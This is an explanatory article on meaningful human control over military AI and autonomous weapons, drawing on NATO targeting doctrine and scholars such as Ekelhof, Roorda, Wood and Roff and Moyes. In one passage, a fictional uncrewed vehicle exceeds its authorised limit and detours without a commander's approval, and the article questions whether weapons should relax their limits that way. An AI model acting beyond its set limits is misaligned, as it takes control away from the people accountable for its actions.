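# Human control of military AI inside institutions and chains of command

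## The problem: a decision to attack is rarely one person's

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough understanding, judgement and power over the use of force for it to count as theirs. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners use the phrase mostly in the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Exactly what the demand requires is disputed. It is also unclear who should meet it, because armed forces seldom leave a decision to attack to one person. Analysts find and describe targets, lawyers and commanders check them, planners match them with weapons, operators carry out the attack, and other staff report on the results. Software now does some of the work of finding targets, and some weapons make the final target selection.

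### Origin and purposes of the demand

The phrase goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on UK policy by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. A minister had just assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence's doctrine writers had already imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports each find to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. Letting the aircraft fire on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", they wrote, and legal so long as the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 replied that a person always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, even when the weapon is fully autonomous. A promise of "human control" therefore excludes very little unless it specifies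 how much control is required.

Article 36 proposed three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator, and others responsible for planning the attack, need adequate information about the target area, why an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements applied to "individual attacks". Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon moves through several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. Others who used the phrase "meaningful human control" soon dropped the reference to attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, listed some of the readings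 this left open in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*: control over weapon systems, over the critical functions of autonomous weapons, or over individual attacks.

The phrase "meaningful human control" includes the word "meaningful" because a human's presence alone proves little. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes used the same example as one of two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The other was the broad agreement that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The button example is the more awkward case for a large organisation, because a military can fill every post in an approval process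 with people who only respond to a prompt.

People want human control of military AI for three reasons, one of which is to keep attacks lawful. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Applying these rules requires judging the situation. In KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, doubts that an autonomous weapon could tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender.

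Interpretations differ on whether international law itself requires human control. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that the law requires every means and method of warfare to comply with its rules but does not explicitly require control. In September 2026, a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons affirmed in its final report that human control and judgement are necessary for compliance with international law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Turkey then said, according to a United Nations transcript, that it reads such references as neither creating new legal standards nor calling for constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

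Control should also leave someone to hold responsible. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomes the UN group's recognition in its draft that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The draft also refers to a "chain of human command and control", which implies that more than one person is involved. Roff and Moyes argue that accountability has an effect before an attack as well as after it, because people who expect to face consequences have a reason to meet the standard. They would hold the organisations that produce the systems accountable, as well as the person whose action sets off the attack.

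The remaining purpose is respect for those who may be killed. Article 36 asked whether it is consistent with human dignity to base a decision to kill on broad parameters that a machine applies mechanically, without human deliberation. KCLU reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called killing by fully autonomous weapons "crossing a moral red line". This purpose has the least support in the official text. Human Rights Watch says the UN group's final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, after Russia, the United States and others pressed for changes. That version also drops references to predictability and reliability, which Roff and Moyes count among the basic elements of human control.

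An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Strikes with a very accurate weapon might be lawful and still kill people whose deaths nobody had considered. An army might name an officer to take the blame for every strike without taking more care over any of them.

Governments have not settled the wording either. Trabucco notes that the US Department of Defense uses the phrase "appropriate human judgment". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that the UN group spent part of a 2025 session on the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks take place, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports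 that the parties did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### How a military decides on a target

A chain of command is the line of authority through which orders pass down a military and reports and responsibility pass up. A targeting process is the sequence of steps by which many people together choose, check, approve, attack and assess targets. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's public doctrine for joint targeting, gives an example of how the two fit together. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, approves the rules of engagement, which govern when and how troops may use force, and the target sets, which are broad groups of connected things commanders may plan to act against. Authority runs from the Council through the Supreme Allied Commander Europe to the commander of a joint task force, and from there to component commands such as the one for air operations. The principle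 is to delegate control as far down as is reasonably possible.

The targeting cycle has six phases:

1. The task force commander turns political and strategic direction into objectives and guidance, and may delegate the authority to validate targets.
2. Staff study the adversary and describe possible targets. A validation board checks these against the commander's aims, the law, the rules of engagement and the credibility of the sources. Targets that pass go on a target list, some of them with restrictions attached. Protected objects go on a no-strike list.
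3. Staff work out which lawful actions would produce the effect the commander wants, and estimate the unintended harm.
4. The commander approves a prioritised list, which amounts to a formal order to the component commands.
5. The component commands plan and carry out the missions, while staff monitor them and direct changes.
6. Staff assess the results, including civilian casualties, and recommend either a further attack or the removal of the target from the list. Their findings feed the next round.

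Most people in this sequence work from what someone else has prepared. The validation board relies on a quality check by the intelligence staff. A component command may receive a target that a different command nominated. Legal advisers review targets and can ask for more intelligence, but commanders are responsible for targeting. A commander with the authority to approve an engagement may pass that authority down if the terms of the delegation permit it. NATO also requires a legal assessment before any engagement, because being on the target list does not make something lawful to attack.

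How orderly this process is depends on how much time there is. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about and plan to attack in advance, either at a set hour or on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear or change during an operation, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these are already on a list, but others are unexpected, and staff have to develop, validate and prioritise them during the operation. The two types overlap, since staff normally plan for an on-call target deliberately and attack it dynamically. NATO uses the term "combat engagement" when there is no time for either. Its targeting procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, so a soldier can return fire without waiting for a validation board.

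### Software that recommends and weapons that select

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions, which people then approve or reject. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news report, gives the examples of Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected targets in Gaza. It warns against automatically treating such systems as autonomous weapons. In NATO's scheme, such software belongs mainly to the second phase, when possible targets are identified. An autonomous weapon selects targets in the fifth phase, during the mission.

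The order of events also differs. With decision support, a person approves a target before the attack. A person activates an autonomous weapon before its sensors determine the target, so the user may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. A remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator makes all of these decisions. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. The test in the UN group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was likewise whether the system can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

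Militaries already had weapons close to this description in 2013. Article 36 discussed sensor-fused munitions, which search a defined area for objects that match a pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strike the first match. The commander positions the search area shortly before launch and cannot then control what the weapon hits inside it. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus could fit the same heat pattern. People control such a weapon through their choice of pattern, area and duration. A commander can reasonably know what else is in the area if it is small and fixed and the search is short, but this becomes harder with a larger area or a longer search.

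### An invented strike

In a hypothetical case, a decision-support system nominates 80 targets in an eight-hour shift, and one lawyer and one commander review every nomination. With no breaks and no other duties, each of them has an average of six minutes per nomination. If they spend half an hour on each of eight hard cases, they have an average of three minutes and twenty seconds for each of the other 72. After one of the approvals, an operator releases a loitering munition, a flying weapon that stays over an area until it finds something to attack. For 40 minutes, it may attack any vehicle of a given type inside a set area.

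Everyone in this process relies on what others supply. The nominations depend on sensor data and on choices by developers and analysts whom the reviewers may never meet. The lawyer judges a file, the commander judges the same file with the lawyer's advice, and the operator receives an approval and a set of parameters, but none of them picks the vehicle. At the average pace, the lawyer and the commander will handle six or seven more nominations before the 40 minutes run out.

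It is unclear whether anyone in this case has control over the attack. The operator takes the positive action that Article 36 asked for, but it is much less clear that anybody has the information. The commander has the authority and six minutes to use it. It is also uncertain what counts as the attack because, as Roff and Moyes concede, the law sets no practical limit on how long a use of force can last and still be one attack. The 40 minutes might be a single attack, which the commander approved at the outset. Or the attack might begin only when the munition selects a vehicle, when the commander is already reading another file.

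Another question is whether one must first decide if the munition is "autonomous". It selects a vehicle after release, which suggests that it is. But people chose the type of vehicle, the area and the time, and an officer might fairly say that this was the selection. The answer has practical consequences because rules for autonomous weapons alone would at most cover the munition, leaving the nominating software and the six-minute reviews unchanged. The label might not matter if what counts is the quality of the human decisions. But if some weapons take a necessary decision away from people however well the staff do their work, somebody has to say which weapons those are.

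There are four views on human control over such decisions. The first is that the military organisation exercises control through the many people who plan, limit and check an attack at different stages. This view draws on the study of targeting practice, which *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) called for. A stricter view is that a person must judge each attack on its own facts. A third, more philosophical view is that control depends on whether the whole system of people and machines responds to the relevant human reasons, and whether its behaviour can be traced to a person who understood both the system and their own responsibility. Sceptics hold that human control in military institutions is only nominal, because the people formally in charge of outcomes do little to change them.

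## The view that the military organisation exercises control

On the first of the four views, usually called distributed control, the organisation around the weapon has control, and no single person holds all of it. Even the person who releases the weapon may know little about the target and may have had no part in choosing it.

### The F-16 pilot

Merel Ekelhof bases her account of targeting on military courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research. One of her examples, which appears in *Autonomous weapons* on the International Committee of the Red Cross's humanitarian law blog, is an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves by satellite to a set of coordinates. Nobody in the treaty talks would call this an autonomous weapon, and a human is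 in the cockpit. Diplomats who speak of "maintaining" human control assume that missions like this one already have it.

Most of the decisions come before take-off. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have checked the compound and approved it as a target. Staff have estimated the collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) and expect it to be low if the crew uses certain techniques. They have recommended the number and type of bombs and chosen the points to hit. The pilot receives the results in a target package, along with the coordinates and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain at night.

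The flight then follows a cycle of six steps, which militaries call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "find" the compound, the pilot flies towards coordinates already in the aircraft's computer until the bombs can reach it. "Fix" normally means confirming the target's identity with sensors. In this weather the pilot will probably never see the compound, and relies on the aircraft, the bombs' guidance and the earlier approval. Tracking takes little effort because a compound doesn't move. The law and the risk to civilians should come up in the "target" step, but others have already dealt with both, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the angle and speed of impact. Commanders often let a pilot strike without a further request for approval when the risk of collateral damage is low. To "engage", the pilot presses a switch at about the moment the computer suggests. In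 the "assess" step, the pilot can report on the strike, but other people may have to find out what it did.

The pilot never gathers intelligence on the target or analyses the law. The pilot could presumably decline to press the switch, but would have little information that might justify refusing. This is uncomfortably close to Article 36's fire-button example. Ekelhof sees a case for saying that the pilot exercises no real judgement, and also for saying that the pilot knowingly uses a weapon with a predictable effect on a known target. She thinks this may be the wrong question, and would rather ask how the military organisation can ensure control over the critical targeting decisions.

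If meaningful control requires the person who releases the weapon to understand and judge the attack, then many ordinary strikes by crewed aircraft lack it. Ekelhof concludes that control must lie elsewhere. A critic could accept the same facts and conclude that these strikes are worse than people assumed, since air forces' usual practice isn't necessarily adequate. But this criticism would apply to a great deal of modern warfare, and autonomous weapons would be a small part of what it covers.

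The example also suits her argument because the target is fixed, the staff had time to study it, the expected harm is low, and the weather prevents the pilot from seeing anything. Ekelhof says that a pilot's role in dynamic targeting may be very different. Sometimes the briefing before take-off contains little more than an area to patrol and a time to be there. The pilot gets the details in flight, and may not learn the type of target or the reason for the strike.

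More broadly, Ekelhof argues that target selection begins earlier than rules for autonomous weapons usually assume. The rules treat it as something a weapon does shortly before it fires, but in NATO practice it begins with the approval of broad target sets, and staff may develop and approve a particular target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting, which is why she prefers the term "autonomous targeting" to "autonomous weapons". Software that finds targets for intelligence staff could affect who dies as much as software inside a missile. She thinks such software could give people more control by improving their picture of the situation, or take away an unacceptable amount of it.

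She also does not assume that the organisation always works well. Political guidance is often broad and vague, which can cause trouble in every later phase. An organisation can also spread decisions among many people without any of them thinking about the operation as a whole. She quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff who get caught up in daily details can slip into "blind target servicing" without a strategy.

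### The point of no return

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, applies a similar account to autonomous weapons. Critics often ask whether a machine could ever tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Roorda replies that the law of armed conflict requires the attack to comply with its rules, but does not require the weapon itself to make these judgements. People can achieve compliance through the weapon's capabilities or by choosing when and where to use it.

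For Roorda, the decision that matters most comes at the "point of no return", after which people can no longer influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that staff can reprogramme in flight, it comes some time after launch, when reprogramming stops being feasible. If a platform searches an area for enemy tanks and fires on those it identifies, the point of no return is the launch of the platform, which may be well before any shot. Whoever lets the process go past this point has to be satisfied that the expected effects will be lawful and within orders. Roorda lists five things that this person needs to know about:

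- the situation at the time
- how the weapon is likely to function and what effects it will have
- how the situation could change before those effects occur
- how accurate the intelligence is
- what the law and the orders require

If the answers aren't good enough, the person should postpone or cancel the attack.

People in this debate often ask whether a human is "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the system's decisions. Roorda thinks an autonomous weapon leaves people out of the loop only if the loop is defined very narrowly. The Dutch approach is to look at the "wider loop", which also includes setting the goals, choosing the targets and the weapon, and setting the conditions for its use. He argues that weapons are never truly autonomous in this sense. They would be autonomous only if machines took over the whole targeting process, including setting the goals, which he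 considers very unrealistic.

Roorda and Ekelhof disagree about how far control is spread. Ekelhof says the demand for meaningful human control wrongly assumes a single ultimate decision, whereas Roorda believes there is a central decision and that one person makes it. The F-16 case is awkward for Roorda because he describes the person who acts at the point of no return as the last one to verify that the effects will be lawful. In this case that person is the pilot pressing the switch, who can verify almost nothing. The commander who approved the mission knew more about the target, but the aircraft could presumably still have turned back after the approval. Roorda could answer that the pilot may rely on what others have checked. That seems reasonable, but the quality of the last decision then depends on work that the person making it cannot inspect.

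### Control over a weapon's whole life

Other versions of this view start before the targeting process, with the people who design and test the weapon. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises a three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies*, describes control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators.

Developers choose the training data, the machine-learning technique and how the screen presents information to the operator. These choices are legal as well as technical. A system that learned from unrepresentative data may keep misidentifying a certain kind of target, and a confusing screen may push an operator towards one answer. Commanders then decide whether to use the system. They can limit it to an area, a period and particular categories of military target, and they are responsible for training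 their units and monitoring updates. Operators watch and adjust the system during use, and stop it if something goes wrong.

Just Security argues that operators, whom the public tends to see as the main safeguard, may in some ways have the least control of the three. The system may act too fast for them to follow, or do nothing for so long that their attention drifts. They may also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Commanders can do more by setting good limits beforehand, but they seldom know everything about how a system will perform, and no testing can cover every situation.

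US policy has included both early and late forms of control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) identifies two of them in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as it stood at the time. One is the "finger on the button", which requires the weapon to complete its attacks within the time that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for more human input. The other is control by design, which includes a legal review, testing of the hardware and software under realistic conditions, and training. A legal reviewer who finds a problem can call for corrections and consider whether the weapon needs special training or rules of engagement.

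A life-cycle account makes it easier to see where a failure began. If an operator has four seconds to react to a display that hides the system's uncertainty, more training won't help much. But the people with the most influence over the system's general behaviour know the least about any particular attack. An engineer who selects training images may affect thousands of later identifications without knowing which country they will take place in. This influence could be called control over the weapon, but it is harder to call it control over the decision to attack particular people on a particular day.

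The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a Dutch proposal, is meant to identify what is missing from such a chain. It sorts the means of control into nine boxes, according to whether they apply before, during or after deployment and to which of three layers they belong. The technical layer concerns the weapon, the socio-technical layer concerns the people working with it, and the governance layer concerns the institutions that supervise both. It fills the boxes with instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use, including the mission mandate, the targeting process, rules of engagement, after-action reports and battle damage assessments.

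They then repeated the exercise for autonomous weapons and found two gaps. Deployment has no independent oversight mechanism, and they expect autonomy to cause difficulties mainly in the socio-technical layer of deployment, where people currently guide a weapon's use. Others who hold this view tend to play down that stage, but plenty of supervision before and after an attack doesn't necessarily make up for its absence while the weapon is searching. The designers suggest new training and institutions, with lessons from each review informing the next round.

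### Command instead of control

Some researchers would replace the phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". A commander is responsible for what subordinates do without directing each of their movements, and perhaps could be responsible for machines in the same way. Two proposals for "meaningful human command" differ in how much freedom the machine would have.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) discusses systems that operate too quickly or too slowly for people to supervise effectively. A defence against missiles or cyberattacks may act before anyone can understand what is happening. An underwater vehicle may do so little for weeks that nobody can stay attentive. Devitt adapts a solution from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive stating which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander could similarly write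 an "advance control directive" authorising a machine's actions during a period when nobody can intervene.

The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, slowing down a fast system so that people could examine each decision and speeding up a slow one. The directive would then describe the system's abilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions and limits that the commander authorises, the legal obligations, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also require records for later review. The person who signs needs detailed knowledge of the system, while more senior commanders need at least a good summary. Devitt adds that commanders who receive only partial or misleading information can't be morally responsible for what they sign, just as a badly informed patient hasn't really consented.

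Australia already has parts of such a structure. Devitt describes an official Australian "system of control" with stages for design, testing and certification, guidance before deployment, the decision to deploy and the decision to use the weapon. Any stage can come under review after an attack, and the military must keep an auditable record of decisions.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison also gives reason for caution, since a lot of evidence suggests that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illnesses take unexpected turns, and people find it very hard to plan for them. She answers that machines are easier to limit than people and won't change their minds about the agreement. This deals with only part of the problem. A directive can fail because the patient's wishes change, but it can also fail because nobody discussed the situation that arises,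 and a machine's faithfulness to its directive doesn't help with that. Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that search for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and defences against cyberattacks. She doesn't endorse any particular autonomous weapon, and claims only that if one is justified, it should have a directive.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend mission command to machines. Under this doctrine, which NATO and many Western armies profess to follow, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result wanted and the acceptable risk. Subordinates work out how to achieve that result and are expected to use their initiative when circumstances change. Hepworth and colleagues argue that continuous supervision of machines cancels out the advantage of speed and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

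They illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft can't reach the unit, and the commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle. Its software proposes three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one, prioritises concealment over speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle and adds 2 to 3 percent, which is within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 percent, but the vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it starts the detour without an answer. The commander receives the message partway through and approves the detour, and the soldier reaches hospital.

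Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as an example of disciplined initiative, and in this scenario it's hard to disagree. But the scenario is an evacuation. If the commander had objected, the vehicle could perhaps have stopped or turned around, and the dispute was over two percentage points of travel time. In an attack, approval that arrives after a missile has hit a house can't change anything. The same reasoning would also allow a weapon that has lost contact to relax one of its limits because doing so serves the commander's broader purpose. That would defeat the purpose of Devitt's directive, which sets out in advance what a machine may do when it is on its own.

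The comparison with human subordinates also has limits. Hepworth and colleagues accept that there can't be mutual trust between a commander and a machine, and suggest that confidence in a tested system may be enough. An army gives a lieutenant discretion partly because the lieutenant understands why the operation matters and can be punished for abusing that discretion. Neither is true of a machine in the ordinary sense, so its commander would need other reasons to give it the same discretion.

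The disagreement over "control" is partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, which is much narrower than what Ekelhof or Roorda means. The commander who set the 5 percent limit was exercising control in the broader sense. It is still disputed whether such limits constrain the machine when it can't communicate with anyone.

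### Weapons that nobody can recall

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, defends the most demanding claim in this group. He argues that by restricting a weapon's capabilities before launch, people can have meaningful control over it even when it selects its own targets and nobody can watch, redirect or recall it afterwards.

Some restrictions are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a large building. Others limit the operation, above all where and when it takes place. Those who deploy the weapon also set the parameters that determine what counts as a target. Wood imagines a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but might mistake a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle for one. Its users could keep it away from building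 sites and farmland, or send it out at night, when farmers are likely to be at home and the tanks still deployed.

Wood borrows the philosopher Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks meaningful control belongs in the policy loop. He says a weapon used this way extends people's will, unlike systems onto which they offload it.

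Wood also argues against requiring control over each individual attack. Such a rule would forbid some defences against incoming missiles, which have to react faster than a person can and which few people object to. It might also forbid older weapons that scatter several warheads over an area, since the user can't foresee exactly what each warhead will encounter. Users also lose control of long-range artillery shells, and of missiles that need no further guidance from them, after release. Wood thinks it absurd to call these weapons inherently wrong for that reason.

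These comparisons count against the idea that control has to continue until impact, but they help less in deciding how much control a particular search involves. An artillery crew can't recall a shell, but the shell goes to a place that somebody chose, whereas a searching weapon goes to an object that fits a description. A missile defence also responds to objects that nobody chose individually, but it operates where almost everything approaching at high speed is hostile, while Wood's tank hunter has to distinguish tanks from bulldozers.

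Wood's definition of control is also rather broad. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and uses that control with criminal negligence. The term can be used this way, but then a military could have meaningful control over its weapons and use them with no idea whom they would hit. The real protection for civilians would come from the duty to use that control carefully. Wood accepts this duty and assumes throughout that the weapons' users act in good faith. He also excludes weapons that go on learning during a mission, and says that responsible use will require narrow limits in space and time.

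### The invented strike again

The invented strike combined six-minute reviews of nominated targets with a munition that had 40 minutes to attack vehicles of one type. A supporter of distributed control would accept that the operator knew little, since the F-16 pilot also knew little, and would ask about the people who built and tested the nominating software, the analysts who supplied its data, and whoever chose the type of vehicle, the area and the 40 minutes. This is a good way to find weaknesses in the arrangement. It shows, for example, that the lawyer's six minutes may matter less than an earlier decision to let the software produce 80 nominations for one lawyer to review.

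But the two cases differ in whether anyone has studied the target. The pilot was ignorant about the compound, but other people had studied and approved it, and their knowledge made up for what the pilot lacked. In the invented strike, nobody has studied the vehicle that the munition eventually hits. The analysts, the lawyer and the commander may know a good deal about the area and about vehicles of this type, but none of them knows that this one will be there, who is inside it or what is next to it. Adding more people to the process doesn't provide that knowledge unless one of them learns about the vehicle before the munition strikes.

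The F-16 case shows only that one person can release a weapon while another knows the target. It doesn't show that an organisation can control an attack when no one in it knows the target. Wood and Roorda say it can, if people know enough about everything the weapon might find. In the invented strike, that depends on facts the example leaves open. If the area is a closed military road and only the enemy has vehicles of this type, the commander may be able to predict the result quite well. If the area includes a market town and the vehicle is a common lorry, neither six minutes nor six hours with a file would be enough.

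### New targets and nearby civilians

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, would keep people as a fail-safe, bearers of accountability and moral agents. They object to the wider-loop approach on the grounds that control at the planning stage fails in dynamic targeting and where civilians are present. Planners can't assess a target that has yet to appear, or people who may enter the area after the weapon's release, as carefully as they can assess a compound that will still be there tomorrow.

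NATO practice gives this objection some support. Roorda distinguishes targets that staff have developed and validated, such as a particular enemy vehicle at a particular location, from targets that only belong to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a member of such a set is found during an operation, dynamic targeting still includes a human check on that individual target. A munition allowed to attack any vehicle of a given type attacks without this check. If the check is worth making when a pilot finds the vehicle, it is unclear why it would be unnecessary when a munition does.

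A proportionality estimate made before launch can also go out of date, for example if a civilian bus stops beside the tank. Attackers must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't lawful, and they can't do this with a weapon that no longer responds to them.

The best reply is that planners should restrict the weapon until their earlier judgement can be relied on. Roorda lists many options. Planners can make the area smaller, shorten the time between the decision and the effect, or choose targets that don't resemble anything civilian nearby. They can also gather more intelligence, give a warning, set up a perimeter, or pick a different weapon. Wood's tank hunter, used at night and away from farms, follows the same approach.

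Limiting how long a munition can search reduces the area that planners need to know about. Suppose the search area is small and vehicles nearby can travel at 60 kilometres an hour. During a 40-minute search, a vehicle that starts 40 kilometres away can reach the area. To be sure what the munition might encounter, planners would need to know about traffic across a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. If the search lasts five minutes, the distance falls to five kilometres and the circle to about 80 square kilometres. A surveillance drone might be able to watch the main roads in a circle that size, and the staff could then have a fair idea of what was coming.

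This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot. One of Roorda's options is to limit operations that lead to dynamic targeting, which amounts to agreeing that planning works less well there. He claims only that autonomous weapons may be lawful in "many situations". Somebody then has to decide which situations qualify, and they can't work that out from the fact that control is distributed. The ICRC post allows for this, since Ekelhof thinks that meaningful human control could still serve as a threshold for acceptable conduct if applied to the whole process.

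The reply also makes the weapon less useful. Militaries want loitering munitions because they can wait for targets that nobody has found yet, and a munition with five minutes to search a small, well-watched area can't wait long. Roorda points out that a more sophisticated weapon might handle more complex missions, but its commander may understand it less well and therefore restrict it more. Commanders will be under pressure to loosen the limits when targets are mobile and communications are poor, which is also when an earlier judgement is most likely to be wrong.

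## The view that a person must judge each attack

Supporters of a stricter view accept that many people prepare a strike, but they say this work amounts to control only if an identifiable person also judges the particular attack on its own facts. An organisation with careful engineers, good lawyers and sensible rules of engagement can still destroy a vehicle that none of its people considered.

Part of the case for this view is that machines can make mistakes a person would easily avoid. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles when testers tried to fool them. Even if autonomous weapons made fewer errors than soldiers overall, they would sometimes make errors that a soldier wouldn't, and somebody looking at the target might catch them. Engineers can test beforehand for errors they know about, and planners can keep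 a weapon away from places where errors are likely, but neither group is watching the target when the weapon misidentifies it.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warn in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, that a failing autonomous weapon could attack a large number of wrong targets. If a person has to judge each attack, the first wrong one may still happen, but someone has a chance to prevent the second.

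Dividing the work also gives everyone a reason to assume that somebody else has dealt with the hard question. The lawyer may trust the analysts' identification, the analysts may expect the pilot to confirm it, and the pilot may take the approval as confirmation. Requiring one named person to judge the attack removes that excuse, but it doesn't give that person the time or knowledge to judge it well.

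### Why the attack is the unit

Under the law of armed conflict, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks. An attack can therefore be unlawful even when it is part of a lawful campaign, so approving the campaign doesn't establish that each attack in it is lawful.

Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that the drafters wanted people to judge each attack. Militaries distinguish between a strategic level, where leaders set the aims of a war, an operational level, where commanders organise campaigns, and a tactical level, where units fight. Roff and Moyes place control at the tactical level, which they regard as the lowest level at which someone must apply legal judgement. In their view, a general's order can't replace that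 judgement, and a weapon may not move from one attack to another until a person has judged the next one and ordered it.

The wording of Article 57 doesn't quite prove this. It mentions people who plan attacks, and these seem to include the joint task force commander, who works at the operational level and approves the list of targets in NATO's process.

The better argument is that a commander needs information about what an attack will involve. If a two-week search across a province counted as one attack, the commander could judge it while being able to predict almost nothing that would happen in it. The law sets no fixed limit on the size of an attack, so armed forces with more capable weapons could gradually stretch the word to cover larger operations. Roff and Moyes want to require human control to prevent this, and they think a promise to comply with the law is too weak without that requirement.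 The reasoning is somewhat circular, because the legal meaning of "attack" is supposed to support the demand for control, but that demand is also needed to keep the meaning narrow.

### What the person needs

Roff and Moyes argue that control starts with technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that users can find out what goals and limits the system follows. Users also need accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and where they will use it. A weapon that behaves well in tests may still be unpredictable on a street its user has been told nothing about. Someone must then start the weapon while the information is still relevant, and there must be a way to intervene in time. Particular people must also answer for what they did or failed to do.

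The condition about intervention is loose. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and if the weapon is too fast for people, another system or process may intervene. A timer that shuts a munition down after five minutes could presumably count. Roff and Moyes also expect several people to share the work, for instance by maintaining the weapon or gathering information about the area. They would build control into the design of weapons before a war and into systems of accountability after it. They value the organisation's work, but don't think it can replace judgement at the tactical level.

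Horowitz and Scharre studied what advocates of human control had written and how armed forces use existing weapons. Their standard has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

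This view rules out Article 36's example of the fire button, but little of what militaries now do. It doesn't require each operator to have the complete picture. Operators may rely on other people's decisions, though not blindly, and each person is responsible for their own part. Nobody has to be able to recall the weapon after launch.

Another difference is that Horowitz and Scharre require a decision about using the weapon, whereas Roff and Moyes require one about each attack. This would matter for Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that can search an area for enemy radars for up to nine hours. An operator who makes an informed decision to launch it, with good reason to think that every radar in the area is military, seems to meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard. Roff and Moyes would still have to ask whether a strike in the ninth hour is part of the attack that somebody judged in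 the first hour. A supporter of distributed control could probably accept Horowitz and Scharre's standard without changing their own view much.

### Different levels for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single rule suits every weapon, so they begin with the person's three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", the person is involved closely enough for a court to hold them criminally responsible if the attack is a crime. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

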